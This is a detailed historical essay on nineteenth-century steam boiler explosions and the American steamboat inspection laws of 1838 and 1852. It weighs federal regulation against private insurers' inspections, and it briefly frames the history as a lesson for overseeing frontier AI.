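# Private inspection, federal law and the decline of steam boiler explosions, with lessons for overseeing frontier AI

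## Why boilers exploded, who inspected them, and what has to be explained

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. The steam has little room to expand, so its pressure rises, and an engine converts that pressure into motion. During the nineteenth century, factories, mines, ships and trains in Britain and the United States came to rely on boilers, which burst often enough to kill thousands of people. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of about 3,270 deaths on American steamboats alone between 1816 and 1848.

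The danger later fell sharply, but people disagree about why. Some credit the US federal steamboat laws. Others credit private insurers, which sent their own engineers to examine the boilers they insured, and still others credit better iron and design. The answer bears on a current dispute over how to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. Some want government regulators to lead, while others would rely first on private assurance, which is checking by insurers, auditors or certifiers outside government.

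### How a boiler works and how it fails

Langlois et al. describe the type of boiler that had become standard on Mississippi and Ohio steamboats by about 1840. It was a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. A fire burned at one end, and two internal tubes, called flues, carried the hot gas through the water. A large boat might have seven of these boilers side by side.

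The safety valve is a plug that a weight or spring holds shut. When the steam reaches a set pressure, it lifts the plug and escapes. A water gauge shows the water level in the boiler. On early boilers, this was a row of small taps that the attendant opened in turn to see whether water or steam came out. Glass gauges became practical only around 1850. The feed pump replaces the water that boils away. On early steamboats the main drive shaft ran this pump, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. Most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks, which Langlois and colleagues link to this arrangement. The remedy was a separately driven pump, known on the rivers as the "doctor", which spread in the years before 1852.

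None of these fittings helped if the crew disabled them. In July 1851, according to Hansard, a speaker in the British Parliament complained that the safety valves of the steamer *Cricket* had stayed tied down for seven days in a row.

Water keeps the iron around a boiler's fire cool. If the level drops too far, the exposed plate overheats, softens and may give way at ordinary pressure. Scale, the mineral crust left by hard or dirty water, has much the same effect because it separates the plate from the water. Corrosion thins the wall from inside or outside, often under brickwork where nobody can see it. Excess pressure can burst even a sound boiler. Some boilers were already weak when they left the maker, with brittle plate, badly fitted rivets, flat ends that flexed with every change of pressure, or an unreinforced manhole in the shell.

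Hot water does most of the damage in a boiler explosion, whatever starts the first tear. Water under pressure stays liquid well above its normal boiling point. When the shell opens and the pressure drops, part of that water flashes into steam and keeps driving the pieces apart. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* equates the explosive effect of a cubic foot of water in a boiler at 60 pounds per square inch to that of about a pound of gunpowder. The American engineer Robert Thurston, cited in the engineering manual *Steam*, estimated that a plain cylindrical boiler at 100 pounds per square inch holds enough energy to throw itself more than three and a half miles into the air. The energy in the water could explain the violence of explosions without the exotic theories of the day, such as steam decomposing into an explosive gas.

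Edward Marten was chief engineer of a British company that inspected and insured boilers. In 1866 he gave the Institution of Mechanical Engineers a tally of every explosion since 1800 for which he could find a record. The 1,046 explosions had killed 4,076 people and injured 2,903.

| Cause assigned by Marten | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Worn-out, corroded or deteriorated plates and rivets | 145 |
| Excess pressure, from wedged or overweighted safety valves or other carelessness | 137 |
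| Faulty construction, missing stays (internal braces) or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes, generally because they were too weak | 119 |
| Shortage of water, scale, or brickwork that exposed plate above the water line to flame | 114 |
| Outside causes, such as lightning or a fire in the building | 9 |
| Too uncertain to classify | 397 |
| Total | 1,046 |

More than a third of the explosions have no cause listed in this table, and Marten thought many of the listed causes were wrong. Still, among the 649 explosions he could classify, every cause accounts for less than a quarter. A measure that addressed only one cause, such as a better pump, would have left most of the danger in place.

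Low water accounts for fewer explosions than contemporaries expected. Marten believed that investigators blamed it far too readily, and he gave the example of a boiler that exploded at Abercarn, in Wales, in 1865. The official explanation was a shortage of water, but the plates above the fire showed no sign of overheating, and the large internal tube was plainly too weak for the pressure. He also pointed to trials in which experimenters had pumped cold water into red-hot boilers without causing an explosion.

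Marten's evidence calls for some caution because his company sold inspections. In 1870 he sorted 219 more recent British explosions by who could have prevented them. He attributed 95 to faults of construction or repair, 62 to faults that only a periodical examination would find and 54 to faults that a careful attendant should have prevented, with 8 left over. He then remarked that periodical examination would have caught nearly all the faults in all three classes. That claim suited his business, but his individual cases are hard to dismiss. At Aberaman, also in Wales, two boilers exploded together in 1864 after water from an iron mine had corroded them for about eight years. People at the works had watched the corrosion advance and judged it harmless.

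### What a pressure test can find

A short formula shows how thinning weakens a boiler. Imagine a length *L* of the cylinder, split in half along its axis. Steam at pressure *P* pushes the two halves apart with a force of *P* × 2*r* × *L*, where *r* is the radius. Two strips of wall, each of thickness *t* and length *L*, hold them together. Dividing the force by the area of the two strips gives the stress in the iron:

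stress = *P* × *r* / *t*

The same reasoning applied to the round ends gives half that figure for the stress along the boiler's length, so the lengthwise seams are the most likely to open.

For example, the U.S. steamboat act of 1852 took as its standard a new boiler 42 inches in diameter, made of quarter-inch iron, and allowed it a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch. The radius is 21 inches, so the stress is 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. If corrosion eats away half the plate, *t* falls to an eighth of an inch and the stress doubles to 18,480, but the reading on the pressure gauge stays the same.

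The act also required a hydrostatic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps it above its working pressure to expose weakness without an explosion. Cold water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy and a failure usually ends in a leak. The act set the ratio of test pressure to working pressure at 165 to 110, or one and a half times. At test pressure, the stress is 13,860 in the sound boiler and 27,720 in the half-corroded one.

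Whether the corroded boiler passes the test depends on its original strength. One British inspection body, the Manchester Steam Users' Association, recommended that a boiler be able to bear five times its working pressure, according to Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*. A new boiler built to that margin, with a stress of 9,240 in use, would burst at about 46,200. It would still pass the test comfortably with half its plate gone. If the wall thinned evenly, the boiler would fail the test only after losing 70 percent of its thickness, and it would burst in ordinary service after losing 80 percent. The test would therefore catch the problem in time only if it were done between those two points.

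A boiler that only just passes a test at one and a half times working pressure will burst at working pressure once it loses a third of its remaining thickness. Where corrosion is fast, that could happen between yearly tests. Marten described a boiler at Sheffield in which a leaking seam had thinned one part of the plate to an eighth of an inch in about a year and a half.

The cold-water test also does not reproduce the strain of heating. A boiler in use expands unevenly, most of all while the fire is getting going. *Steam* gives this as the probable reason a boiler could crack at moderate pressure soon after passing the test. No test can rule out that the water will later run low or that an engineer will tie down the safety valve.

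Marten granted that a hydrostatic test finds bad workmanship in a new boiler and reaches places an inspector cannot crawl into. But he knew of old boilers that had withstood double their working pressure while dangerously corroded, and he thought the surest method was to examine every part, inside and out, at frequent intervals. Langlois and his co-authors take nearly the opposite view of American steamboats, regarding even thorough visual inspection as essentially useless without a hydrostatic test. Both may be right about the boilers they had in mind. The western steamboat fleet had an average age of only a little over three years, so poor construction would have been a large part of the problem. Marten dealt with factory and colliery boilers that had often worked for ten or twenty years and had had time to corrode.

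### Steamboats, stationary boilers and locomotives

Steamboats, factories and railways came under different inspectors, and at very different dates.

Steamboats were the first to come under American federal law. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* in July 1838 and set up a stricter system for passenger boats in 1852.

No such law covered stationary boilers, which powered or heated factories, mills and other buildings on land. Bartrip explains in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that Parliament legislated for passenger steamships and trains but left out land boilers. A factory inspector who found a dangerous boiler had no power to act. Private bodies filled the gap, starting with the Manchester association in 1854. Inspecting insurers, which insured boilers against explosion and sent their own engineers to examine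 them, followed in 1859. The leading American example is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), which opened in 1866. American states adopted most of their boiler codes in the twentieth century.

In the United States, federal inspection took longest to reach locomotives. Federal inspection of locomotives began with *An Act To promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* (1911), eighty years after the country's first fatal locomotive explosion.

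The two favourite explanations, law and insurance, therefore mostly concern different boilers. HSB did not exist in the 1850s, so it cannot explain what happened on the rivers in that decade. The steamboat laws gave nobody the right to enter factories, so at most they could have helped factories indirectly, by spreading knowledge or by training engineers who later worked on land. Only better engineering could apply to all three groups of boilers, and it competes with law as an explanation for steamboats and with insurance for factories.

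The main dates are these:

- **1816:** A boiler bursts on the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts it as the first deadly explosion on an American steamboat.
- **1823:** France sets safety standards for boilers on ships and in factories.
- **1830:** The *Helen McGregor* explodes at Memphis and kills perhaps sixty people. The US Treasury then pays for boiler experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, which run from 1831 to 1836.
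- **1831:** The locomotive *Best Friend of Charleston* explodes and kills its fireman, the first American railroad worker to die in service, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993).
- **1838:** The *Moselle* explodes near Cincinnati in April and kills about 150 people. Congress passes the first federal steamboat inspection law in July.
- **1852:** Congress passes the second steamboat law.
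- **1854:** British mill owners found the Manchester Steam Users' Association. The Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* describes it as the first boiler inspection authority in Britain.
- **1859:** The association's chief engineer leaves to help found the Steam Boiler Insurance Company, the first to insure against explosions.
- **1866:** HSB opens in Connecticut.
- **1882:** The British Parliament passes the Boiler Explosions Act. Until the 1880s a coroner's inquest had been the only official inquiry into an explosion on land.
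- **1902:** Britain regulates factory boilers for the first time, by Fressoz's account.
- **1911:** Congress brings locomotive boilers under federal inspection, and in 1915 it extends the law to the whole locomotive.

### What would have happened anyway

If a law or an insurer reduced explosions, then more boilers would have exploded without it, with everything else unchanged. Nobody observed that alternative, which historians call a counterfactual. All the evidence on boilers is an attempt, good or bad, to estimate it.

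The crudest way to judge a law's effect is to compare the years before it with the years after. This is a poor guide because the number of explosions depends on how much steam people are using as well as on how dangerous each boiler is. A contributor to Scientific American made this comparison for the 1852 act, recalling that before it passed "disasters were constantly on the increase" and that few explosions had followed.

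On the western rivers, the number of explosions rose slightly between 1838 and 1850 while the explosion rate fell. The figures that Langlois and colleagues assembled work out at about 14 explosions in 1838 and about 16 in 1850. Over the same period, travel grew from roughly 590 million to 1,620 million person-miles, a person-mile being one passenger or crew member carried one mile. The rate therefore fell from 0.0236 to 0.0099 explosions per million person-miles, a drop of more than half before the 1852 act existed.

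British counts are misleading in another way. Bartrip reports 104 recorded explosions in the 1840s, 248 in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s. Some of the rise came from better record-keeping and some from the growth of steam power, so the counts alone don't show that insurers, who were spreading fast in the 1860s, made boilers more dangerous. These two causes may not explain all of the rise, since Bartrip finds that deaths between about 1840 and 1869 grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. But horsepower is an awkward measure, because one large boiler may do the work of several small ones. A more natural rate for land boilers is explosions per 10,000 boilers a year, which requires a count of the boilers.

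Even a well-measured explosion rate has to be compared with an estimate of what would have happened without the 1852 act, because steamboats may already have been getting safer. Langlois and colleagues made that estimate by projecting the earlier pattern forward. Their projection implies about 22 explosions in 1853, when 5 took place, and about 10 in 1860, when 6 took place. The difference might be credited to the law, but only on the weak assumption that nothing else changed around 1852. Doctor pumps and glass gauges had only just come into wide use. If most of their benefit came after 1852, the projection is too high and part of the difference is due to the equipment rather than the law.

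The effect of insurance is also hard to judge because owners chose whether to buy it. Careful owners may have been more likely to choose inspection, which would create a selection effect. If the mill owners who bought policies already cleaned their boilers and hired competent attendants, their boilers would have exploded less often than their neighbours' even if the insurer's engineer had never visited.

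Moral hazard has the opposite effect, because an owner has less reason to take care once someone else bears the loss. Fressoz writes that William Fairbairn, the engineer who led the founding of the Manchester association, opposed insuring boilers for this reason. The association instead offered its members five inspection visits a year.

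## Experiments on why boilers burst, 1831 to 1836

On 24 February 1830, a boiler exploded on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* as it was about to leave Memphis. The usual estimate is about sixty deaths, though *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) gives forty. In May the House of Representatives told Samuel Ingham, the Secretary of the Treasury, to report on how to prevent such accidents. Ingham hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers would not help them. Bernhardt describes a customs surveyor who repeatedly visited one boat in New York harbour and always found the captain absent or indisposed.

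The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the use of science in the mechanical trades, had meanwhile opened its own inquiry. According to *Invention & Technology*, its committee planned to collect reports and look for patterns in them, and did not expect to run experiments because the Institute had just spent its donors' money on a costly study of waterpower. The Institute's *Explosions of Steam Boilers* includes several letters written in 1830 from New Albany, a river town in Indiana.

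In late August Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor at the University of Pennsylvania, listed the experiments and estimated that they would cost about $1,500. Ingham agreed, and historians often call this the first federal grant for scientific research. Without it, the committee would probably have gone no further than its questionnaires.

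### Two small boilers and a quarry

Bache's team built two test boilers. One was a cylinder 14 inches long and 8 inches across, with brass ends and glass walls so the experimenters could watch the water. The other was iron, three feet long and a foot across, and stood in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers for the water and the steam, and a gauge for comparing the indicated water level with the true one.

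The team also measured how the pressure of steam rises with its temperature. Steam in contact with water has only one pressure at each temperature, so a device that responds to heat can also guard against excessive pressure. The historian of science William Whewell records that the American measurements reached 346°F, or a little over nine atmospheres. French scientists had already measured up to 24 atmospheres, but the American range included the 110 pounds per square inch that Congress later set as its standard for steamboats.

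In some tests, the team burst boilers on purpose in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia. A boiler exploded even when they raised the pressure slowly, contrary to the belief of many western steamboat men that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. A gradual rise was enough if the stress in the iron came to exceed the iron's strength.

### Explosive gas and overheated steam

The team disproved a popular theory that hot iron split the water in a boiler into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Some witnesses had reported a blue flame just before a boiler burst, which seemed to fit the theory. Very hot iron can pull the oxygen out of steam, but the oxygen binds to the metal, so the hydrogen has nothing to burn with.

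The inventor Jacob Perkins and others had another theory: water thrown into steam much hotter than the water below it would flash into vapour and burst the boiler. Steam can get this hot when the water level falls and the fire heats bare metal. Bache's team injected water into hot, dry steam and found that the pressure fell, and that it fell further as they added more water.

A rough calculation shows why spraying cold water into overheated steam lowers the pressure. Suppose the spray cools a pound of steam from 800°F to 300°F. The steam gives up about 200 British thermal units of heat. Turning a pound of cold water into steam takes about 1,100, so the spray adds only about a fifth of a pound of new steam. The boiler now holds 1.2 times as much steam, but the steam's absolute temperature (measured from absolute zero) is only 0.6 times what it was. Pressure in a closed vessel is roughly proportional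 to the amount of steam multiplied by its absolute temperature, and 1.2 × 0.6 is 0.72, so the pressure drops by more than a quarter.

Hot metal holds far more heat than hot steam. Walter Johnson, a chemist on the committee, plunged heated iron into water and measured the steam it produced. Nine pounds of red-hot iron made about one pound of steam. Johnson calculated that steam made this way could raise the pressure in a typical boiler to 906 pounds per square inch, more than eight times the 1852 standard.

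That result supported a common fear on the rivers. When passengers crowded to one side of a boat, the boat tipped and water drained out of the boilers on the higher side, leaving their flues bare. When the boat righted itself, the water ran back over the hot iron. But the figure of 906 pounds was calculated rather than measured in a real boiler. In the trials that Marten later cited, red-hot boilers took in cold water without exploding, perhaps because the heat left the metal too slowly or the steam could escape.

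### Gauges, fusible plates and iron

Engineers checked the water level with small taps called gauge cocks. Boiling water foams, and foam can reach a tap well above the true level, so an engineer could check the taps properly and still leave the flues uncovered by water. The Institute's report found the taps inadequate, and in 1840 the US Senate Committee on Commerce put the error at up to six inches.

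The tests also exposed a fault in a safety device that French law had required since 1823. The device was a thin plate of lead and tin that covered a hole in the boiler and was supposed to melt at a chosen temperature to let the steam out. Bache wrote in 1831 that people could rely on these plates "confidently", but his later experiments proved him wrong. Pressure squeezed the parts of the alloy that melted first out through the hole, leaving a gritty mass that melted at a higher temperature and kept blocking the steam. One kind of plate held even above the temperature at which its original alloy turned liquid.

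Bache's solution was to enclose the alloy in a case, so that the steam could heat it without pressing on it. Bernhardt traces this idea to a sketch that the inventor Cadwallader Evans published in 1832. He also argues that nearly the whole programme of experiments was meant to produce a safety device that responded to heat. He infers this, as the published reports contain no statement of that aim, but tests of fusible alloy do take up almost a fifth of the final report.

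Johnson led a separate group that tested how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper. Bache's group found that boiler metal grew weaker if it was repeatedly heated and cooled with no water against it. A boiler that had often run low on water might therefore burst later at normal pressure, even with plenty inside. Such an explosion would have looked mysterious to anyone who knew only the boiler's condition that day, which may help explain the appeal of theories about gas and electricity.

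The Institute sent Congress its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. It also recommended government inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules, so the researchers evidently did not expect knowledge alone to prevent explosions.

### Whether the findings reached the rivers

Langlois and colleagues suggest that the federal government may have improved safety more by paying for research and spreading the results than by regulating. They credit better machinery and management for much of the fall in the explosion rate before 1852. If engineers and builders were learning how to prevent explosions, the research results could have helped them.

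But much of the improvement came too early for the Institute's findings to explain it. In figures compiled by Langlois and colleagues, explosions averaged 0.038 per million person-miles from 1825 to 1829 and 0.018 from 1831 to 1835. In 1837 and 1838, just after the main report appeared, the rate was about the same as in 1835. It fell by more than half in 1839, but that was also the first full year under the 1838 steamboat law, which the report had influenced.

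Few people on the rivers seem to have read the report. The Franklin Institute published the first part as an 84-page document with plates, and there were only 500 separate copies of the report. The Institute's journal also printed the findings in instalments, and Congress received them with the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Secretary of the Treasury* (1836). But a steamboat engineer, who might have trained for only three months, was unlikely to read either.

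In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report on boiler explosions, a much larger printing than before. Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, had completed the report in December 1848 and included long extracts from the Institute's work. The Senate committee had estimated that the country had about 1,000 steamboats in 1839, so even a much larger fleet could have had several copies per boat. Langlois and colleagues call 1849 arguably a watershed in public understanding, but they do not trace who received the copies or what readers did with them.

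In December 1850, the *Knoxville* exploded at New Orleans. Thomas Haldeman, the captain of a nearby boat, wrote that the *Knoxville*'s engineer had refused a pamphlet on boiler explosions that same day, saying that he understood his business. Haldeman complained that too many engineers thought books had nothing to teach them. He was an enthusiastic supporter of the pamphlet's author, Cadwallader Evans, so he had a reason to tell the story.

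Mistaken theories also lasted for decades. In 1840 the Senate committee still blamed many western explosions partly on foam that flashed into steam when it met overheated vapour, four years after the Institute had refuted the idea. *Boiler Explosions* reports that in March 1872 a trade magazine was still arguing against the theory that electricity made boilers explode. Marten complained that British investigators of the 1860s were still too quick to blame low water.

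Steamboat men already knew from experience that low water was dangerous, even if they misunderstood why, so these errors don't prove that engineers worked unsafely. An engineer who kept the flues covered with water because he feared exploding hydrogen would have been as safe as one who had read Bache. Correcting the theory might therefore have changed little about how engineers ran their boilers.

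The statistics are also inconclusive. To check their result for the 1852 law, Langlois and colleagues tested whether the explosion rate shifted in 1850, using a dummy variable equal to zero before that date and one afterwards. The estimate was −0.556 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a 43 percent lower explosion rate. Its *t*-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, was −1.35, short of the magnitude of about 2 usually needed for statistical significance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 75 percent to a rise of about a third.

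Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. The variable stays at one until 1860, so it also picks up any effect of the 1852 law. Glass gauges, separately driven pumps and wrought-iron boiler ends were also spreading around the time of the Patent Office report. And if knowledge spread slowly, its effect would be part of the long downward trend, where it would be hard to separate from the effect of small improvements mechanics made through trial and error.

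The Institute's research most clearly affected steamboats through regulation. Evans developed his enclosed alloy into a "safety guard" that sounded an alarm when a boiler overheated. The 1852 law required such devices to shield the alloy from steam pressure, as Bache had recommended, and by 1855 the Treasury had installed Evans's guard on hundreds of boats. Bernhardt concludes that it apparently did not work well. Engineers called it a nuisance, the government prosecuted one of them for interfering with it, and it fell out of use by the early 1860s. In this case, research needed a law to change practice, and the change may not have made anyone safer.

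To show that research improved safety on its own, historians would need to connect it to changes on particular boats before 1852. They might learn from distribution lists which river towns received the Patent Office report. They could then use repair bills, builders' contracts and engineers' letters to check whether equipment or habits changed sooner on boats based in those towns than on others. If so, explosions from causes the report explained, such as bare flues, should also have fallen faster on those boats than explosions from other causes.

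Boats that carried no passengers would offer another useful comparison. They stayed under the weak 1838 inspection system for many years after 1852, but their engineers could read the same reports and buy the same pumps. If they became safer as quickly as passenger boats did, the 1852 law would deserve less credit. Historians would still have to separate the effects of the research and the pumps.

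## What the steamboat laws required and how they were enforced

Several states passed steamboat laws before Congress did. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826, and Louisiana, Indiana, Kentucky, Illinois and Wisconsin followed during the next decade. Invention & Technology calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state. Congress could regulate trade between states, as the Supreme Court had confirmed in 1824, but it was slow to use this power on steamboats. An 1832 bill would have paid for inspections with federal money and banned crews from building up steam at a landing without enough water in the boilers, but it failed. In January 1838 the Senate passed a bill, but the House refused to pass it.

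Three months later, on 25 April, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. White (2019) recounts in *Blood and Steam* that the boat was reputed to be the fastest on the water and that its captain was eager to keep that reputation. One man had gone ashore before it left because he thought the crew careless. White gives the death toll as 81, the Senate Committee on Commerce as 120, and Langlois and colleagues as 151. The mayor of Cincinnati held a meeting the next day and called on Congress to act. The House dropped its opposition, and the bill became law on 7 July.

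### Five dollars an inspection

Under the 1838 act, any steam vessel carrying goods or passengers needed a new federal licence from October, and the owner had to give the customs officer a certificate of inspection to obtain or renew it. The penalty for running without a licence was $500 for each offence, half of which went to the informer. Judge Betts of the federal court in New York imposed this penalty in the case of the *Daniel Jackson*, which had run on a ferry route without an inspection or a licence. It was easy to prove that a boat had no licence, but much harder to make sure that an inspector had done any work before he signed the certificate.

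An owner or captain who wanted an inspection applied to the local federal district judge, who appointed one or more people with suitable skills. Congress barred anyone with an interest in making engines or boilers from serving as inspectors, but not people with a stake in steamboats. The owner paid each inspector $5 a visit. The act required a hull inspection once a year and a boiler inspection every six months, so a man who did both could earn $15 a year from each boat. He would have needed 100 boats to make $1,500, the salary a later law set for an inspector at St Louis.

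An inspector received $5 whether he glanced at a boat or spent a day examining it, and Langlois and colleagues note that he had no other pay for the job. He could also lose business by being strict, since the act did not stop an owner whose boat had failed from trying another inspector.

The inspector had to state whether, in his opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The act specified no test, minimum plate thickness or pressure limit. In 1840 the Senate committee reported that inspectors seldom if ever used a hydrostatic test, because the law did not require one. Some had issued certificates without going aboard, on the captain's word that everything was in order. The act provided no punishment for this, not even dismissal.

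It is also unclear what effect an inspector's unfavourable opinion had. *Invention & Technology* says the act provided virtually no means of stopping a boat that failed inspection. Betts read the act more strictly and thought a customs officer could not enrol a boat unless the inspectors had certified it as strong enough. Even on his reading, an owner only had to find an inspector willing to sign.

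The act contained one specific rule about running a boiler, which required the captain to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the steam pressure down. The penalty for breaking it was $200. The Senate committee thought the rule could cause the accidents it was meant to prevent. On a boat whose feed pump stopped with the engine, an open valve could let the water boil away until the flues were uncovered.

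### Why few victims sued

The committee disagreed with opponents of regulation, who argued that owners and engineers already had every reason to be careful because owners could lose their boats and engineers their lives. It said that owners generally ran their boats through agents, who might judge their own success by the dividends they paid, and that engineers grew used to danger. It added that insurance reduced the owner's risk "without abating that of the public", a case of moral hazard.

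Congress tried to strengthen these incentives with penalties imposed after an accident. President Andrew Jackson had asked for criminal penalties in 1833, according to the writer Mike Konczal, and the 1838 act included them. Any captain, engineer, pilot or other crew member whose negligence caused a death was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour.

The act also helped victims who sued a boat's owners for damages. An injured person normally has to prove negligence, which is difficult when the main evidence is a wrecked boiler. The act made the explosion itself *prima facie* evidence of negligence, so the court would presume the owner negligent unless the owner could show otherwise. On paper, this gave owners a strong reason to keep records, hire sober engineers and test the boilers, if only to have a defence.

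Yet few people sued. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and partly to the fact that many owners were judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay damages. The presumption of negligence made a case easier to win, but it didn't help victims collect from these owners. An explosion could also destroy the boat, which may have been the most valuable thing a court could have seized.

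The trial of Charles Farnham, captain of the *Reindeer*, exposed a different problem with the criminal penalty. The boat was landing passengers at Bristol, on the Hudson River, in 1852 when its boiler exploded and killed many people. Prosecutors charged Farnham with manslaughter for failing to have the safety valve opened at the dock. Betts and a jury heard *United States v. Farnham* in the federal circuit court in New York in January 1853. The 1838 act still applied because the explosion predated the new rules.

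Betts sided with the prosecution on most points of law. He held that the government did not have to show that Farnham meant any harm, and that even slight negligence was enough. A captain could not leave the valve to the engineer's discretion, however skilled the engineer was. Engineers testified that on a coal-burning boat it was quicker and safer to open the furnace doors than to open the valve. Betts told the jury that this was no defence, because Congress had required captains to use the valve.

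The cause was hard to prove. Betts told the jurors to convict only if the closed valve had led to the explosion, and to acquit if a hidden weakness would probably have burst the boiler even under cautious use of steam. The presumption of negligence did not apply, because it covered only suits for damages. The inspection certificate was of little help. It suggested that the boiler could bear 50 pounds per square inch, but the inspectors had no authority to test this under pressure or to make the crew keep to that limit. The certificate was also nearly six months old, and the boat had been racing competitors since it was issued.

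The jurors asked to hear the relevant sections again, deliberated for another hour and could not agree, so Betts discharged them without a verdict. The weak inspection system had also weakened the criminal law. A recent pressure test would have given the jury some idea of whether the boiler was sound, and a binding limit would have given it a standard for judging how much steam Farnham carried.

### Salaried inspectors and a pressure test

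Congress replaced this system for passenger boats on 30 August 1852, after another run of disasters. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, counts more than 700 deaths in seven boiler explosions during the previous eight months. That seems high, since figures from Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in the whole year, though they exclude the eastern rivers and the coasts.

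The new law put two inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers, in each of 25 customs districts. The local customs collector, the district judge and a supervising inspector chose them, and the Secretary of the Treasury had to approve the choices. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who checked the local inspectors' work and met at least once a year to write rules. These officials became the Steamboat Inspection Service.

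Congress set local inspectors' salaries at $200 a year in Vermont and up to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans, and each supervisor's at $1,500, for a total of about $56,000. Each owner still owed a yearly fee of $20 to $35, depending on the size of the boat, so Langlois and colleagues are only partly right that the change made the government pay for inspections instead of the owners, as western owners had wanted. At $25 a boat, covering the salaries would have taken fees from about 2,250 boats. The Senate committee had estimated a fleet of only about 1,000 in 1839, so taxpayers probably paid a share.

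More importantly, owners now paid the customs office, and an inspector earned the same salary whether he passed a boat or failed it. If he accepted any other payment, he lost his post and could go to prison. Knowingly signing a false certificate was also a crime. He could not inspect a boat in which he or a business associate had an interest. If one board refused a certificate, no other board could examine the boat until the owner had corrected the faults, so an owner could not simply try another board.

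Inspectors also had to give every boiler a hydrostatic test before use and once a year afterwards. The test pressure had to be at least one and a half times the working pressure for the high-pressure boilers usual in the West, and at least one and a third times for low-pressure boilers.

Inspectors had to rate every high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with the act's standard boiler, which could work at 110 pounds per square inch. A boiler of radius *r* and thickness *t* (both in inches) reaches the same stress as the standard one at

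*P* = 110 × (*t* / 0.25) × (21 / *r*)

A boiler 48 inches across with the same plate would be limited to about 96 pounds. For a 42-inch boiler whose plate had worn evenly to three-sixteenths of an inch, the limit would drop to about 82 pounds. An owner who kept an old boiler in service therefore had to accept less power, if the inspector noticed the wear.

Much of the act concerned what crews did between inspections:

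- **Feed water:** The boat needed a reliable supply for its boilers whether it was moving or not, so a pump that stopped with the engine was no longer enough by itself. An engineer who let the water fall to less than three inches above the flues faced a $100 fine, and six to eighteen months in prison if an explosion followed.
- **Safety valves:** Anyone who overloaded or blocked a valve faced a $200 fine and up to eighteen months in prison. Accounts of the act often describe a compulsory locked valve, but the text left the decision to the inspectors, who could put one valve out of the crew's reach if they thought safety required it.
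- **Plate:** Iron for new boilers had to carry a stamp giving the maker's name, the place of manufacture and the quality of the metal. This allowed an inspector to trace bad iron to its source.
- **Licences:** Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which they had to renew every year. The board examined an engineer's knowledge, experience, character and "habits of life". It could summon witnesses and revoke a licence for negligence.

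An engineer with no savings had little to lose from a lawsuit for damages, but he could lose his trade if his licence was revoked. The local boards could revoke a licence on proof of negligence or incompetence, without waiting for an explosion or persuading a jury of its cause. Collectors in the eastern and central districts also exchanged the names of people who had been refused a licence or had lost one, which made it harder for them to start again in another port.

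| | 1838 act | 1852 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the inspectors | The district judge, when an owner or captain applied | Local inspectors: customs collector, district judge and supervising inspector, with Treasury approval. Supervisors: the President, with Senate consent |
| Who paid them | The owner, $5 to each inspector per visit | The Treasury, by salary. Owners paid the customs office $20 to $35 a year |
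| What they tested | Whatever they chose, every six months for boilers | Boiler strength by yearly hydrostatic test, plus valves, gauges, plate and water supply |
| Main sanctions | $500 for running without a licence, prison for fatal negligence, presumption of negligence in damages suits | Loss of the boat's papers or of a crew member's licence, and fines or prison for unsafe operation |
| Vessels covered | Steam vessels carrying goods or passengers | Most passenger steamers, but not ferries, tugs or freight boats |

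In return, according to Langlois and colleagues, owners persuaded Congress to remove the presumption that an explosion proved negligence. The 1852 act did not name the section containing that presumption, and it repealed only the parts of earlier laws that conflicted with its own rules. But it set out new grounds for damages, making captains and owners fully liable when a breach of the safety rules or a known defect injured a passenger. If these replaced the old presumption, as Langlois and colleagues believe, an injured passenger once again had to find out what had gone wrong.

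Congress thus relied more on inspection and less on lawsuits. Since victims had seldom used the presumption, owners probably gave up little in practice. Freight boats and other vessels that carried no passengers stayed under the 1838 system, with its $5 inspectors, even though their crews faced the same danger.

### The fight over the safety guard

The 1852 act required each high-pressure boiler to carry a piece of fusible alloy that would melt and release steam if the boiler became too hot. The Treasury chose Evans's safety guard, which Bernhardt calls the centrepiece of the department's safety programme in the mid-1850s. Officials saw it as protection against careless or incompetent engineers because it worked without the engineer's help.

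The margins in the act help to explain why the alloy was hard to make reliable. On existing boats, the alloy on the outside boilers had to melt at the temperature reached at the highest permitted pressure, and the alloy on the inner boilers at 10 pounds above that. Steam is about 344°F at 110 pounds per square inch and about 350°F at 120 pounds, so an error of six degrees in the melting point would shift the alarm by 10 pounds. If the alloy melted too early, the guard would interrupt a boat working within its limit, and if it melted too late, the crew would get no warning. From 1854 the chemist James Booth ran experiments for the Treasury to find a more accurate mixture.

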